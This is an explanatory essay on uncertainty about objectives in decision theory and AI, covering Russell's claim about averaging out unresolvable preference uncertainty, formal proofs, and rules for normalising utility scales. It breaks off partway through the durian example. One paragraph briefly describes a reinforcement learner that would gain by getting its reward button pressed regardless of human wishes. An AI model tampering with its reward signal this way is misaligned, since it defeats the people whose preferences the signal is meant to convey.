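# Why uncertainty about objectives matters: averaging it out versus learning preferences while acting

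## What does it mean to be uncertain about one's objective?

A decision-maker is uncertain about its objective when it does not know exactly what to aim at. A doctor choosing a treatment for a patient she has just met does not yet know how the patient weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one. A diner choosing among dishes he has never eaten and a computer program booking flights for a stranger face the same problem. Decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence (AI) all study choice under uncertainty, but for most of their history they treated the world as uncertain and the objective as known. Whether uncertainty about the objective should change what a sensible decision-maker does depends on whether there is still a chance to learn more about it.

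### Utilities, rewards and policies

An objective is usually written as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the better of two gambles has the higher average, weighted by probability. This average is called the expected utility. Suppose a commuter's best outcome is getting a seat on the train (1) and her worst is missing the train (0). If she is indifferent between standing for certain and taking a 70% chance of a seat with a 30% chance of missing the train, then standing has a utility of 0.7. She should run to an emptier carriage if that gives her an 80% chance of a seat and a 20% chance of missing the train, but she should stand if the chance of a seat is only 60%. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C) chooses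 as if maximising expected utility. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

Many objectives concern a long course of events, and a reward function is handier for these. It assigns a number to each step, and the utility of the whole course is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a person in a garden. Smelling a rose brings a positive reward, though not if repeated a hundred times in a row, and pricking a finger brings a negative one. The value of being in the garden depends on everything that follows, which might include a wedding or a prison sentence. Reward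 functions are often simple even when utilities are complicated. In backgammon, the reward is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192, but the value of a position halfway through depends on every dice roll that might follow.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, based on what the decision-maker has observed so far. For example, a gardener's policy might be to water the beds only if the soil is dry and the forecast shows no rain. The standard model for finding good policies is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states (dry soil, moist soil), actions (water, leave alone), transition probabilities (how likely moist soil is to dry out overnight) and a reward function. If the gardener can't see how wet the soil is at root depth and has to judge by the leaves, the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

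Learning about an objective means revising probabilities in light of evidence. For example, a host thinks there is a 20% chance that a new dinner guest is vegetarian, which is her prior. She then remembers that he refused ham at a party last week. A vegetarian would always refuse it, and she thinks a meat-eater would do so a quarter of the time. Of 100 such guests, all 20 vegetarians and 20 of the 80 meat-eaters would refuse, so her posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The refusal is preference evidence because its probability depends on which candidate objective is the true one. A remark about the weather would have left her at 20%, since vegetarians and meat-eaters make such remarks equally often.

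### The world, the effects and the wish

Prenatal testing shows how uncertainty about objectives differs from other kinds of uncertainty. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) presents an algorithm for advising pregnant women on two tests for chromosomal abnormalities. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more, but is more accurate and can be done earlier. An adviser does not know whether the fetus has Down's syndrome (the state of the world), whether a given test would cause a miscarriage in this pregnancy (the effect of an action), or how this woman compares losing the pregnancy with having a child with Down's syndrome (the objective). Clinical statistics help with the first two, but for the third they provide at most a starting guess, based on what other patients preferred.

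Clinics often dealt with the problem by using a single "universal" utility function, which led to the recommendation that all women over 35 have a test. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice in their model depended considerably on the woman's own utility function, so this recommendation was bound to be wrong for some women.

The organisation theorist March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, writes that rational choice requires one guess about future consequences and another about future preferences. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, formalises this distinction by separating a "state of nature", which determines what physically happens after a choice, from a "state of mind", which determines how good that result is. The two can still be correlated. Houlding imagines a cake shop that sells carrot cake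 on some days and sponge on others. If the owner is good at guessing what his customers will like, a customer's beliefs about her own taste and about which cake is on sale will be correlated, even though her taste does not itself determine which cake he sells.

The doctor and the diner are both unsure of an objective, but the doctor can ask her patient what he wants, while the diner has nobody to ask and must taste the food to find out. The patient knows what he wants, at least in Russell's sense that he acts as if he knew it, much as people can tell "cat" from "cut" by ear without being able to write down the rule. Houlding gives the diner's problem to a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. The shopper can look at the banana, smell it and consult friends, but cannot try it before buying. Sellers offer test drives and free samples because buyers are often in this position.

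Both cases can be written as probabilities over candidate utility functions. They differ in practice because a person who provides the evidence may teach, mislead or keep quiet, unlike an object such as a banana. The two cases can also combine, as when an assistant serves someone who is still discovering what she likes.

Being unsure of a preference is also different from having a preference that changes. Houlding assumes that true preferences stay fixed and only beliefs about them change. Someone who starts to enjoy olives at forty may have discovered a liking they already had or acquired a new one, and only the first case fits this assumption.

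### Russell's claim

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell (2022) claims that a decision-maker can average away uncertainty about its objective if that uncertainty cannot be resolved. In his words, it can be "integrated out of any decision problem", so that a single known objective, the average, takes the place of the uncertain one. He also claims that this replacement is invalid if more evidence about the true objective might arrive.

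Suppose the host can make a beef stew or a lentil curry. A meat-eater values the stew at 1 and the curry at 0.6, while a vegetarian values the stew at 0 and the curry at 0.8. If her guest is equally likely to be either, the average objective gives the stew 0.5 and the curry 0.7. If she has to cook now and cannot reach her guest, she loses nothing by cooking for an imaginary guest with those average values, because expected utility is itself an average. But if she can phone the real guest, the imaginary one becomes a poor guide. His preference for the curry is already settled, so a host who plans for him has no reason to make a call that might lead her to make the stew instead.

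The averaging assumes that both sets of numbers share a scale, so that 0.8 for a vegetarian is exactly as good as 0.8 for a meat-eater. This has to be assumed because each utility function has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Boutilier (2002) acknowledges this in a footnote in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* and advises the "disquieted reader" to think of utility as money.

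Russell uses the claim to contrast two ways of building AI. In what he calls the standard model, people write down an objective and put it into the machine, which then pursues it. For example, a route-finder receives a cost function and a goal, and a reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and a discount factor. In the model he proposes, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. For Russell, the main difference is that preference information flows from people to machines at "run-time", while the machine is acting, rather than when its makers design or train it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model "unary", because the machine pursues its objective on its own, and the new one "binary", because it couples a machine to a person. He counts choices and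 commands as evidence of preferences, but also inaction, permissions, the things people make and the institutions they live under. The standard model remains as a special case, for tasks where people can write the objective down completely and correctly.

Russell argues that the usual theory of reinforcement learning misdescribes the reward signal. Reinforcement learning may look like a counterexample because a system often starts without knowing its reward function and learns it from reward signals, so it seems to receive preference information at run time already. But when a person presses a button marked "good", the press is evidence, possibly noisy, about what the person values, and the theory treats it as the value itself. A machine built on that theory would do best by getting the button pressed all the time, whatever the person wanted. A machine that treated the press as evidence would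 gain nothing by tampering with it, because that would only spoil its source of information.

### Why so few asked, and who did

AI took the objective as given, and so did other fields. Control theorists minimise a cost function, operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists maximise utility, welfare or profit. Russell remarks in his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI* that all these fields assume the utility comes from outside. The assumption is odd in AI, because during the 1980s the field gave up the idea that a machine could know for certain the state of the world or the effects of its actions. Researchers still assumed a known objective, even though they were then working on problems such as recommending medical treatments, where the preferences of patients, families, doctors and insurers plainly differ from case to case.

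In the 2022 essay, Russell says it is unclear why AI researchers neglected uncertainty about objectives, but he had already suggested a reason in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. In an ordinary MDP or POMDP, the best policy under an uncertain reward function is the same as the best policy under its expected value. Researchers who knew this might reasonably have concluded that there was nothing to study, and overlooked the condition that the environment must reveal nothing further about the reward. Russell presents this as a conjecture ("One reason may be"). It has some support in the way Chajewska and colleagues briefly dismiss the rule of acting on the mean utility as "easy (and well-known)". But they then consider what to ask the patient next, so not everyone who knew the rule overlooked the possibility of learning more. Another explanation is that much of AI developed through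 work on puzzles and games, where the objective is specified in advance.

The subject has a longer history outside mainstream AI. In the 1970s Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, whom Houlding credits with introducing "adaptive utility", modelled consumers who learn their own utility functions by experience. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu and only later an item from it. Such a person may strictly prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to any restaurant that serves only one of the two. This preference would be strange if she already knew what she would order. Kreps proved that such choices can be explained as those of a person "uncertain about future tastes".

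Menu choices do not fully reveal that uncertainty. A diner who insists on having fish available may expect a mild craving with high probability or a strong one with low probability, and she would choose the same restaurant either way. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard representations therefore cannot separate tastes from beliefs, and adds observable states of the world to the model to distinguish them.

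Computer scientists working on decision aids began to study uncertainty about objectives around 2000. Chajewska and Koller, in *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000), observed that decision theory does not traditionally allow for uncertainty over utility functions. They proposed treating a person's utilities like any other unknown quantity, with probabilities estimated from a database of other people's answers. Boutilier then wrote the adviser's problem as a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The actions are questions, each of which carries a penalty, and final decisions, which end the process. Boutilier noted elsewhere that a probability distribution over utility functions is central to games with incomplete information, in which players do not know one another's payoffs. Russell's description of uncertainty about objectives as "surprisingly understudied"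 is therefore fair to most of AI but less so to neighbouring fields.

Houlding made an earlier version of the two-part claim in 2008. In a one-off decision, uncertain preferences lead to the same choice as their average, and they make a difference only when someone faces several decisions in turn and can learn in between. Russell's version is more exact because it focuses on evidence rather than the number of decisions. A gardener who makes a thousand choices for an absent owner without ever learning about her tastes can keep acting on the average of her possible preferences. That average is no longer enough if he can phone her and ask what she wants before he cuts down the pear tree.

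## When can an uncertain objective be replaced by its average?

Suppose someone is buying a cake for a new colleague, who is equally likely to be a carrot-cake lover or a sponge lover. A carrot-cake lover values carrot cake at 10, sponge at 0 and chocolate at 6. A sponge lover values sponge at 10, carrot cake at 0 and chocolate at 6. Under the average objective, carrot cake and sponge each score 5 and chocolate scores 6, so the buyer should get the chocolate cake, although it is neither type's favourite.

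Philosophers call choices like this Jackson cases, after Frank Jackson's example of a doctor with three drugs. One drug helps the patient a little, one cures him and one kills him, and the doctor can't tell the last two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* credit Donald Regan and Derek Parfit with cases of the same structure. Averaging differs from acting on the single most probable objective, because a buyer who did that would never choose chocolate, whatever the probabilities were.

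### The proof for a single choice

Write p(θ) for the probability that θ is the true objective, q(o | a) for the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and u_θ(o) for the utility of that outcome under θ. The expected utility of action a is then

Σ_θ p(θ) Σ_o q(o | a) u_θ(o)

= Σ_o q(o | a) Σ_θ p(θ) u_θ(o)

= Σ_o q(o | a) ū(o).

The first line is the action's expected utility under each objective, averaged over objectives. The second line has the same terms in a different order, with q(o | a) factored out of the inner sum because that probability is the same whichever objective is true. That inner sum is the average objective, written ū in the third line.

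Suppose a mystery box contains carrot cake with probability 80% and chocolate cake with probability 20%. The box is worth 9.2 to a carrot lover and 1.2 to a sponge lover, which averages 5.2. Under the average objective, carrot cake is worth 5 and chocolate cake is worth 6, so the box is also worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2.

### The proof for a long run of choices

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved the same result for Markov decision processes in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Their method produces a probability distribution over reward functions, because many different rewards usually explain the same behaviour, and they needed to know which policy to follow given that distribution.

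Their proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. If R lists the reward of each state and T holds the transition probabilities under the policy, the values of the states are (I − γT)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of the inverse gives the expected number of visits to each state from a given start, with later visits discounted. For example, if γ is 0.9 and a policy makes 4 discounted visits to state A and 6 to state B, its value is 4R(A) + 6R(B). The value is 4 if only A has a reward of 1, and 6 if only B does. If those two cases are equally likely, the expected value is 5, which is also the policy's value under the average reward of ½ in each state.

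Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, restate the result for MDPs that may have infinitely many states. Write J_R(π) for the expected discounted return of policy π under reward function R, S_t for the state at step t, and R̄ for the average reward function. Then

E_R[J_R(π)] = E_R[ E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ R(S_t) ] ]

= E_π[ E_R[ Σ_t γᵗ R(S_t) ] ]

= E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ E_R[R(S_t)] ]

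= E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ R̄(S_t) ] = J_R̄(π).

The first line is the definition. The second swaps the order of the averages over reward functions and courses of events, which is valid by Fubini's theorem if the total is bounded and the reward function is independent of the course of events. The third moves the average inside the infinite sum, which is valid by the bounded convergence theorem, and the last substitutes the definition of R̄. Since π was arbitrary, every policy has the same value in the averaged problem as in the uncertain one. The ranking of policies is therefore the same in both problems, and so are the optimal policies.

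Schwarzer and colleagues needed this lemma because they train a model to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples where the true reward is known. A model trained to minimise squared error converges on the average reward given the observed behaviour so, by the lemma, optimising its prediction is the best anyone can do with that evidence. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target. The model's only evidence was gestures toward the target, with no picking or placing. The resulting policies covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward. All the evidence in this set-up comes before the robot starts acting, so the remaining uncertainty can safely be averaged out.

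The same argument extends to partially observable problems (POMDPs). There the policy reacts to observations, whose probabilities depend on the hidden physical state. As long as those probabilities don't also depend on the reward function, each course of events is equally likely under the policy whichever reward function is true, so the swap in the second line is still valid. The usual notation can obscure this condition because it lists a reward among the events at each step. If the decision-maker sees that reward, she receives evidence about the reward function. The lemma avoids this problem by considering only policies that react to the current state.

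### What happens must not depend on the true objective

Learning is the most important way the independence assumption can fail, because a decision-maker who responds to evidence about preferences will act differently under different objectives. But the assumption can also fail in a single choice with nothing to observe beforehand.

Houlding's cake shop, from the previous section, is an example. Suppose one shop sells only chocolate cake, and a second sells either carrot or sponge, depending on which its owner thinks his customers want. The customer doesn't yet know which of those two she likes better, and the three cakes have the values given above. If the owner always guesses right, the second shop is worth 10 to her under either objective, and she should go there. But under the average objective, carrot and sponge are each worth 5, so she would go to the first shop for a chocolate cake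 worth 6. That would be the right choice if the owner tossed a coin to decide which cake to sell. The second shop is better if he guesses right more than 60% of the time.

There are two ways to fix the calculation. One is to average the scores of whole options instead of the scores of outcomes. The second shop then gets (10 + 10)/2 = 10 and the first gets 6. This always works, even when the decision-maker can learn, because it is the definition of expected utility. However, it doesn't provide a single utility function over outcomes that an ordinary planning algorithm can use. The other way is to describe the outcomes more fully. Houlding also imagines a kiosk that sells only ice cream or only hot dogs, depending on the manager's guess about the weather. The customer's taste depends on the weather too, so taste and stock are correlated, but they become independent once the weather is known.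 Scoring "ice cream on a hot day" and "ice cream on a cold day" as separate outcomes therefore makes the average valid again.

Russell states that unresolvable uncertainty about objectives can be integrated out of "any" decision problem. This is true on the first reading, but if he means averaging utilities outcome by outcome, the independence condition must also hold.

The probabilities of the objectives must also be the same for every policy. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014), a technical note from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explicitly assumes that an agent's actions can affect the outcome but not which preferences it ought to follow. If the buyer could talk her colleague into liking sponge, the chance that he likes sponge would depend on what she did, and no single set of weights would work for all her options.

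### The criterion must be linear and the averages must exist

Expected utility is linear in the objective, so a policy's score under a half-and-half mixture of two objectives is halfway between its scores under each. Other criteria are not linear. Suppose the buyer only cares about the chance that her colleague values the cake at 8 or more. Carrot and sponge each have a 50% chance of that and chocolate has none, so she should avoid chocolate even though it has the highest average. Risk-averse criteria depart from linearity in the other direction, by giving extra weight to the objectives under which an option does badly.

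Ramachandran and Amir slightly overstate when averaging works. They measure a policy's loss by calculating how far its value falls short of the best possible from each starting state, then combining these shortfalls with a p-norm. For p = 1 this is the sum of the shortfalls, and for p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares. They state as a theorem that the average reward gives the policy with the lowest expected loss for every p, but their proof only supports p = 1.

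The difference shows in a small case with two equally likely objectives and two starting states, with a separate choice at each. At the first start, option a has a shortfall of 0 under objective 1 and 9 under objective 2, while option b has shortfalls of 10 and 0. At the second start, option c has shortfalls of 9 and 0, while option d has shortfalls of 0 and 10. Maximizing average reward selects a and c, whose average shortfalls are 4.5 each, against 5 each for b and d. With p = 2, the pair a and c has a loss of 9 under either objective. The pair a and d has no loss under objective 1 and a loss of about 13.5 under objective 2, for an average of about 6.7. A decision-maker who measured loss this way should prefer a and d, because their average loss is lower when both shortfalls occur under the same objective.

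The averages must also be finite. In an infinite list of candidate objectives, the nth could have probability 1/2ⁿ and assign a value of 2ⁿ to x and twice that to y. Every candidate ranks y above x, but each adds 1 to the average for x and 2 to the average for y, so both averages are infinite and can't be used to rank y above x. Ramachandran and Amir prevent this by capping the size of any reward and requiring γ to be below 1. With a cap of 1 and γ = 0.9, no return can exceed 10. Schwarzer and colleagues also allow γ = 1 if the rewards stop after a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, a policy that earns 1 at every step forever and one that earns 2 would both have infinite returns, even under a single known objective.

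### An average can differ in form from every candidate

In both proofs the reward function is uncertain but the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor is uncertain, averaging still works, but the result is no longer an ordinary discounted objective.

Suppose someone manages money for a client whose discount factor is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The average objective gives a reward at step t the weight ½ × 0.9ᵗ + ½ × 0.5ᵗ. The first four weights are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427, and the ratios between successive weights are 0.7, about 0.76 and about 0.81. The ratio keeps rising toward 0.9, so no single discount factor reproduces the average.

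The manager's best choice therefore depends on when the offer comes. If she can have 10 now or 13 one step later, she should take the 10, because the 13 is worth only 13 × 0.7 = 9.1 now. If she can have 10 at step 5 or 13 at step 6, she should wait for the 13, because the two are worth about 3.1 and 3.6 when valued from the start. She should still wait when step 5 arrives, although she would take the 10 if she restarted the clock and applied the original average again. So the best policy has to keep track of time, even though it wouldn't need to under either candidate objective alone.

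The manager becomes more patient over time without observing anything, so she isn't learning, though it might look that way from the outside. By step 5 the impatient candidate has discounted the remaining rewards so heavily that the patient one holds 95% of the weight. If patient clients also tend to want different things from impatient ones, each kind of reward needs its own schedule of weights, and the average can't be split into one average reward function and one average discount schedule.

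The calculation also gives a reward at step 0 the same weight under both candidates. We could instead make the weights of all steps add up to the same total under each, which would shrink the patient candidate's numbers to a fifth of their size relative to the impatient one's. The ranking of plans under each candidate would stay the same, but the average would be different.

### The problem of scale

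Because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, a sponge lover who values the three cakes at 0, 30 and 18 makes the same choices as one who values them at 0, 10 and 6. But when the tripled values are averaged with the carrot lover's 10, 0 and 6, the result is 5, 15 and 12, so the buyer should now get the sponge.

Adding a constant to all the sponge lover's numbers doesn't change which cake wins. If they all go up by 100, the averages become 55, 55 and 56, and chocolate still wins. But changing the unit, which multiplies the sponge lover's numbers by some factor k, can change the winner. The averages are then 5, 5k and 3 + 3k, so chocolate wins when k is between ⅔ and 1½, carrot wins below that range, and sponge wins above it. Watching the colleague choose among cakes would not reveal k, because he would make the same choices whatever its value.

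The difficulty is worse when some candidate objectives produce much larger numbers than others. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong considers someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Suppose she is 99% sure of the first and 1% sure of the second, and can create either one person with a welfare of 10 or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. Creating one person scores 10 under both theories. Creating a thousand scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so the weighted average favors the thousand even though she is almost sure of a theory that ranks that option lower. Armstrong then adds an "exponential" utilitarianism, which multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population. Its numbers are so large that it determines the choice at almost any probability,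 however small.

The equivalence theorem doesn't help here. It establishes that the average of particular numbers can replace the uncertainty about them, but not where those numbers came from.

### Boutilier's conditions

In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) uses "expected expected utility" to mean the quantity this section has been computing, which is the expected utility of a decision averaged over possible utility functions. He points out that decisions based on it are sensitive to how each utility function is represented, and asks when the axioms of decision theory justify using it.

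His answer, as Houlding reports it, is a condition called extremum equivalence. Every candidate utility function must have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and must give these two the same pair of values, such as 1 and 0. The decision then becomes a compound gamble, in which the first stage determines the utility function and the second determines the outcome.

We can apply this to the cakes by taking a weekend in Paris as the agreed best outcome and food poisoning as the agreed worst. Suppose a carrot lover is indifferent between a carrot cake and a gamble with equal chances of Paris and food poisoning, which gives carrot cake a utility of 0.5. In the same way, the carrot lover might give sponge 0.4 and chocolate 0.46, while a sponge lover might give carrot 0.4, sponge 0.7 and chocolate 0.58. The average for sponge is 0.55, which now means the overall chance of Paris in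 a compound gamble that is as good as the sponge cake. Carrot averages 0.45 and chocolate 0.52, so the buyer should choose the sponge. Measured against Paris and food poisoning, a sponge lover's feelings about cake are three times as strong as a carrot lover's, which we could not have learned from choices among the cakes alone.

The method still assumes that the gap between Paris and food poisoning is equally large whichever taste the colleague has. But he might feel everything three times as strongly, including the weekend and the illness, and he would accept exactly the same gambles.

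Houlding objects that the condition is too strong. Someone unsure whether she prefers apples or bananas may well be unsure which is her best outcome, so none of her options need be best under every candidate objective. Even if the candidates agree on the best and worst outcomes, she may want to allow for caring more about the matter under one candidate than under another.

His alternative is to compare pairs, each consisting of an outcome and a "state of mind" in which to receive it. The best pair gets 1, the worst gets 0, and hypothetical gambles between those two fix all the others. In his example, a patient is choosing a treatment, and scores its side-effects (s) and its speed of recovery (t) from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. In one state of mind she cares only about speed, and her utility is t. In the other she gives both equal weight, ½s + ½t. A perfect treatment in the first state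 of mind is the best pair and the worst possible treatment in that same state is the worst pair. On reflection, she judges that a perfect treatment in the second state would be worth 0.7 on this scale and the worst one 0.2. Her second utility function should therefore be 0.2 + 0.5 × (½s + ½t), which covers half the range of the first. (The constants Houlding prints, 0.3 and 0.4, are a slip, since they would put the worst treatment at 0.3.)

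This is more general than extremum equivalence but harder for the patient, because she has to say how she would choose between gambles on her own state of mind, even though nobody can ever offer her such gambles. Houlding admits the task is "far from trivial" and suggests describing each state of mind in familiar terms, for instance as one in which bananas are as nice as her favourite food. If she can't make such comparisons at all, the remaining option is to give up the axiom that any two gambles can be compared and accept that some decisions will have no best answer.

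### Loudness

Fallenstein and Stiennon show that probability and scale enter a decision only as a product. They rescale each candidate utility function so that it runs from 0 to 1, and write scale(u) for the range it covered before. The expected utility of a strategy is then

Σ_m p(m) × scale(u_m) × (expected value of the rescaled u_m) + a constant,

where m runs over the candidates. The constant is the same for every strategy and can be dropped. Dividing the products p(m) × scale(u_m) by their total gives a set of weights that add up to 1, and the weight of a candidate is what they call its loudness.

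In the tripled cake example, both tastes have probability ½ and their ranges are 10 and 30, so their loudnesses are ¼ and ¾. Weighting the rescaled values (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.6) by these loudnesses gives the cakes 0.25, 0.75 and 0.6, in the same proportions as 5, 15 and 12. A buyer who thinks the two tastes are equally likely but sponge lovers are three times as intense will therefore make the same choices as one who thinks they are equally intense but sponge lovers are three times as common.

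One reason to keep probability and scale separate might be that people have sensible intuitions about probability. Fallenstein and Stiennon agree that they do, but doubt that people have sensible intuitions about scale, though they cite the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that intuition often does support comparisons of strength between moral theories. They think the doubt is most serious when the uncertainty is about another agent's preferences. The utility function is then just a compact description of what that agent would choose, and there may be no fact about whether its preferences would be "twice as strong" under one hypothesis as under another. If the scales are arbitrary, the loudnesses are too, even if someone chose the probabilities carefully.

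Evidence still changes loudness in the normal way. If an observation is four times as likely under one candidate as under the other, it multiplies the ratio of their loudnesses by four, provided the scales stay fixed. But evidence of this kind can't correct the scales the decision-maker started with.

### Rules for setting the scale

A decision-maker with no agreed extremes and no intuitions about strength can use a mechanical rule. Each of the rules below rescales every candidate objective before averaging, which cancels an arbitrary factor such as the tripling. With the three original cakes and equal probabilities, all of the rules select chocolate, but they disagree when the list of options changes.

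The range rule sets the utility of the worst available option to 0 and the best to 1. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) note that it is customary in research on preference elicitation. It is also the basis of relative utilitarianism, a theory of how to combine different people's preferences. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) studies a version that adds up these rescaled utilities and gives a constant 0 to anyone who is indifferent between all options. Armstrong calls the range rule the "dumbest" of the candidates but finds that it has the best formal properties, such as being unaffected when the same option is listed twice.

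Its weakness is that terrible options affect the result even if nobody would choose them. Suppose the shop also stocks a liquorice cake, which a carrot lover values at −20 and a sponge lover at 0. The carrot lover's range grows from 10 to 30, so his preferences among the other cakes count a third as much as before. Carrot, sponge and chocolate now score 1, 1.67 and 1.47 in total, so the buyer switches from chocolate to sponge. Armstrong worries that a rule like this also encourages extortion.

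The variance rule gives every candidate the same variance across the available options. The 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty* defends it in the chapter *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that it comes closest to giving each theory or person an "equal say". Armstrong also reports Owen Cotton-Barratt's finding that the rule discourages strategic exaggeration in some circumstances. Because the rule uses every option, a single extreme option has somewhat less influence, though the liquorice cake still tips the decision to sponge.

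Armstrong mainly objects that the variance rule depends on irrelevant details. Suppose the decision-maker will learn the colour of the ink on a document before she acts, and the colour doesn't matter under any candidate objective. She can then make separate plans for blue and black ink. If the two colours are equally likely, this halves the variance that the decision contributes. An objective whose stakes lie mainly in that decision then gains weight relative to the others, because the rule scales up objectives whose variance falls. The range rule is unaffected, since the ranges of the separate plans add up to the same total.

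A third rule sets the gap between the best option and the average option to 1. Armstrong found this the most appealing, on the grounds that an agent's job is to move things from a random outcome to the best one. But the average depends on how someone counts the options. If the shop displays the sponge in both a red box and a blue one, the list has four items. The average item is then worth 4 to a carrot lover and 6.5 to a sponge lover, so the gaps up to their favourites are 6 and 3.5. Dividing by those gaps gives totals of 1.67 for carrot, 2.86 for sponge and 2.71 for chocolate, so the buyer switches to sponge because of the packaging.

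Armstrong later proposed a different baseline in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). It replaces the random option with a "random dictator", who picks one of the candidate objectives at random and chooses the best option under that objective. With the cakes, that means an even chance of carrot or sponge. Extra boxes don't change the baseline, and neither does the liquorice cake, since no dictator would choose it.

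| Rule | Original three cakes | Sponge listed twice | Liquorice cake added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | chocolate | chocolate | sponge |
| Variance | chocolate | chocolate | sponge |
| Best against average option | chocolate | sponge | sponge |
| Best against random dictator | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |

The random dictator is flawed too, because it counts probability twice. Suppose the buyer is 58% sure that her colleague is a carrot lover. The odds are about 1.4 to 1, and plain averaging still favours chocolate, by 6 to 5.8. But the dictator is now more likely to pick carrot, so the carrot lover's gap to the baseline is smaller. Dividing by this smaller gap gives his preferences extra weight on top of their higher probability. The effective odds rise to about 1.9 to 1, so the buyer chooses carrot.

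All these rules can also give bad results if the decision-maker applies them to each decision separately. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation and similar approaches can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the decision-maker takes seriously. For example, she might give three moral theories equal credence and face three offers in turn. Each offer is worth +1 according to two of the theories and −10 according to the third, which is a different theory each time. Because she can only accept or refuse, the range, variance and best-against-average rules make the stakes equal for all three theories, so the two in favour outweigh the third and she accepts. The random dictator rule gives the third theory only half the stakes of each of the others, so she accepts under that rule too. After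 three offers, her total is 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 according to every theory.

She would avoid this by rescaling once, over complete plans for all three offers. Each theory then has the same total range of 12, the loss of 10 counts ten times as much as a gain of 1, and she refuses every time. Armstrong's definitions use complete policies in this way. But this requires the decision-maker to foresee every decision she will face, and the scale still depends on what she believed when she set it. A reader of Armstrong's 2019 post gave the example of someone who rescales while unsure how big the universe is. If she later finds that the universe is larger than she expected, total utilitarianism will determine almost all of her decisions, and if the universe is smaller, the theory will have almost no influence.

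### A shared yardstick

Another approach is to compare theories using what they have in common. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), argues that theories which share enough principles can often be compared precisely, even if no method works for all theories. For example, two versions of utilitarianism might agree about the value of human happiness and disagree only about animals. It is then natural to give human happiness the same number in both and measure the disagreement about animals on that shared scale.

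Money is the obvious way to compare the strength of a person's preferences under different candidates. In the discussion of Armstrong's first post, a commenter suggested giving one dollar the same value under every candidate, which is similar to Boutilier's advice to think of utility as money. If a carrot lover would pay $2 to swap a sponge cake for a carrot cake and a sponge lover would pay $6 for the opposite swap, then the tripled numbers are right and the buyer should get the sponge. Unlike the statistical rules, this one doesn't depend on which other cakes the shop sells, and it uses facts that a buyer could in principle find out. But it assumes that a dollar matters equally to both possible colleagues, which will be wrong if carrot lovers tend to be richer.

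The dollar works less well as a common unit for moral theories. A theory that places almost no value on money would get an enormous weight, because everything else it values would be worth a huge number of dollars. The commenter proposed using a broad basket of resources to reduce this problem, but then noticed a second one. Under a theory with diminishing returns, each dollar is worth more when less money goes to the theory's aims. Setting the value of a dollar equal across theories then lowers that theory's weight, so its aims receive even less money and, in the limit, none. The commenter concluded that the dollar rule was still sane for learning a person's values, but not for handling uncertainty about morality.

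## Why does the average fail once evidence about preferences can arrive?

The cake buyer in the previous section chose chocolate, worth 6 to either kind of colleague, because she couldn't find out which kind he was. Suppose she can text him from the shop and he answers truthfully. She then buys carrot cake if he prefers carrot and sponge if he prefers sponge, and the cake is worth 10 either way. Before she texts him, she doesn't know what he will reply, but she knows that asking will raise the value of her purchase from 6 to 10.

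A buyer who planned with the average objective would buy chocolate whatever he answered, so she would have no reason to text.

### The durian example

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig illustrate the problem with a choice between two ice creams in the fourth edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A customer can buy vanilla, which is worth $1 more to her than it costs, or durian, a fruit she has never tried. Some people adore durian and others find it disgusting. She thinks a durian ice cream is equally likely to be worth $100 or −$80 to her, and it costs $2. Its average net value is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × (−82) = $8, compared with $1 for vanilla, so she should buy the durian if she can't taste it first.

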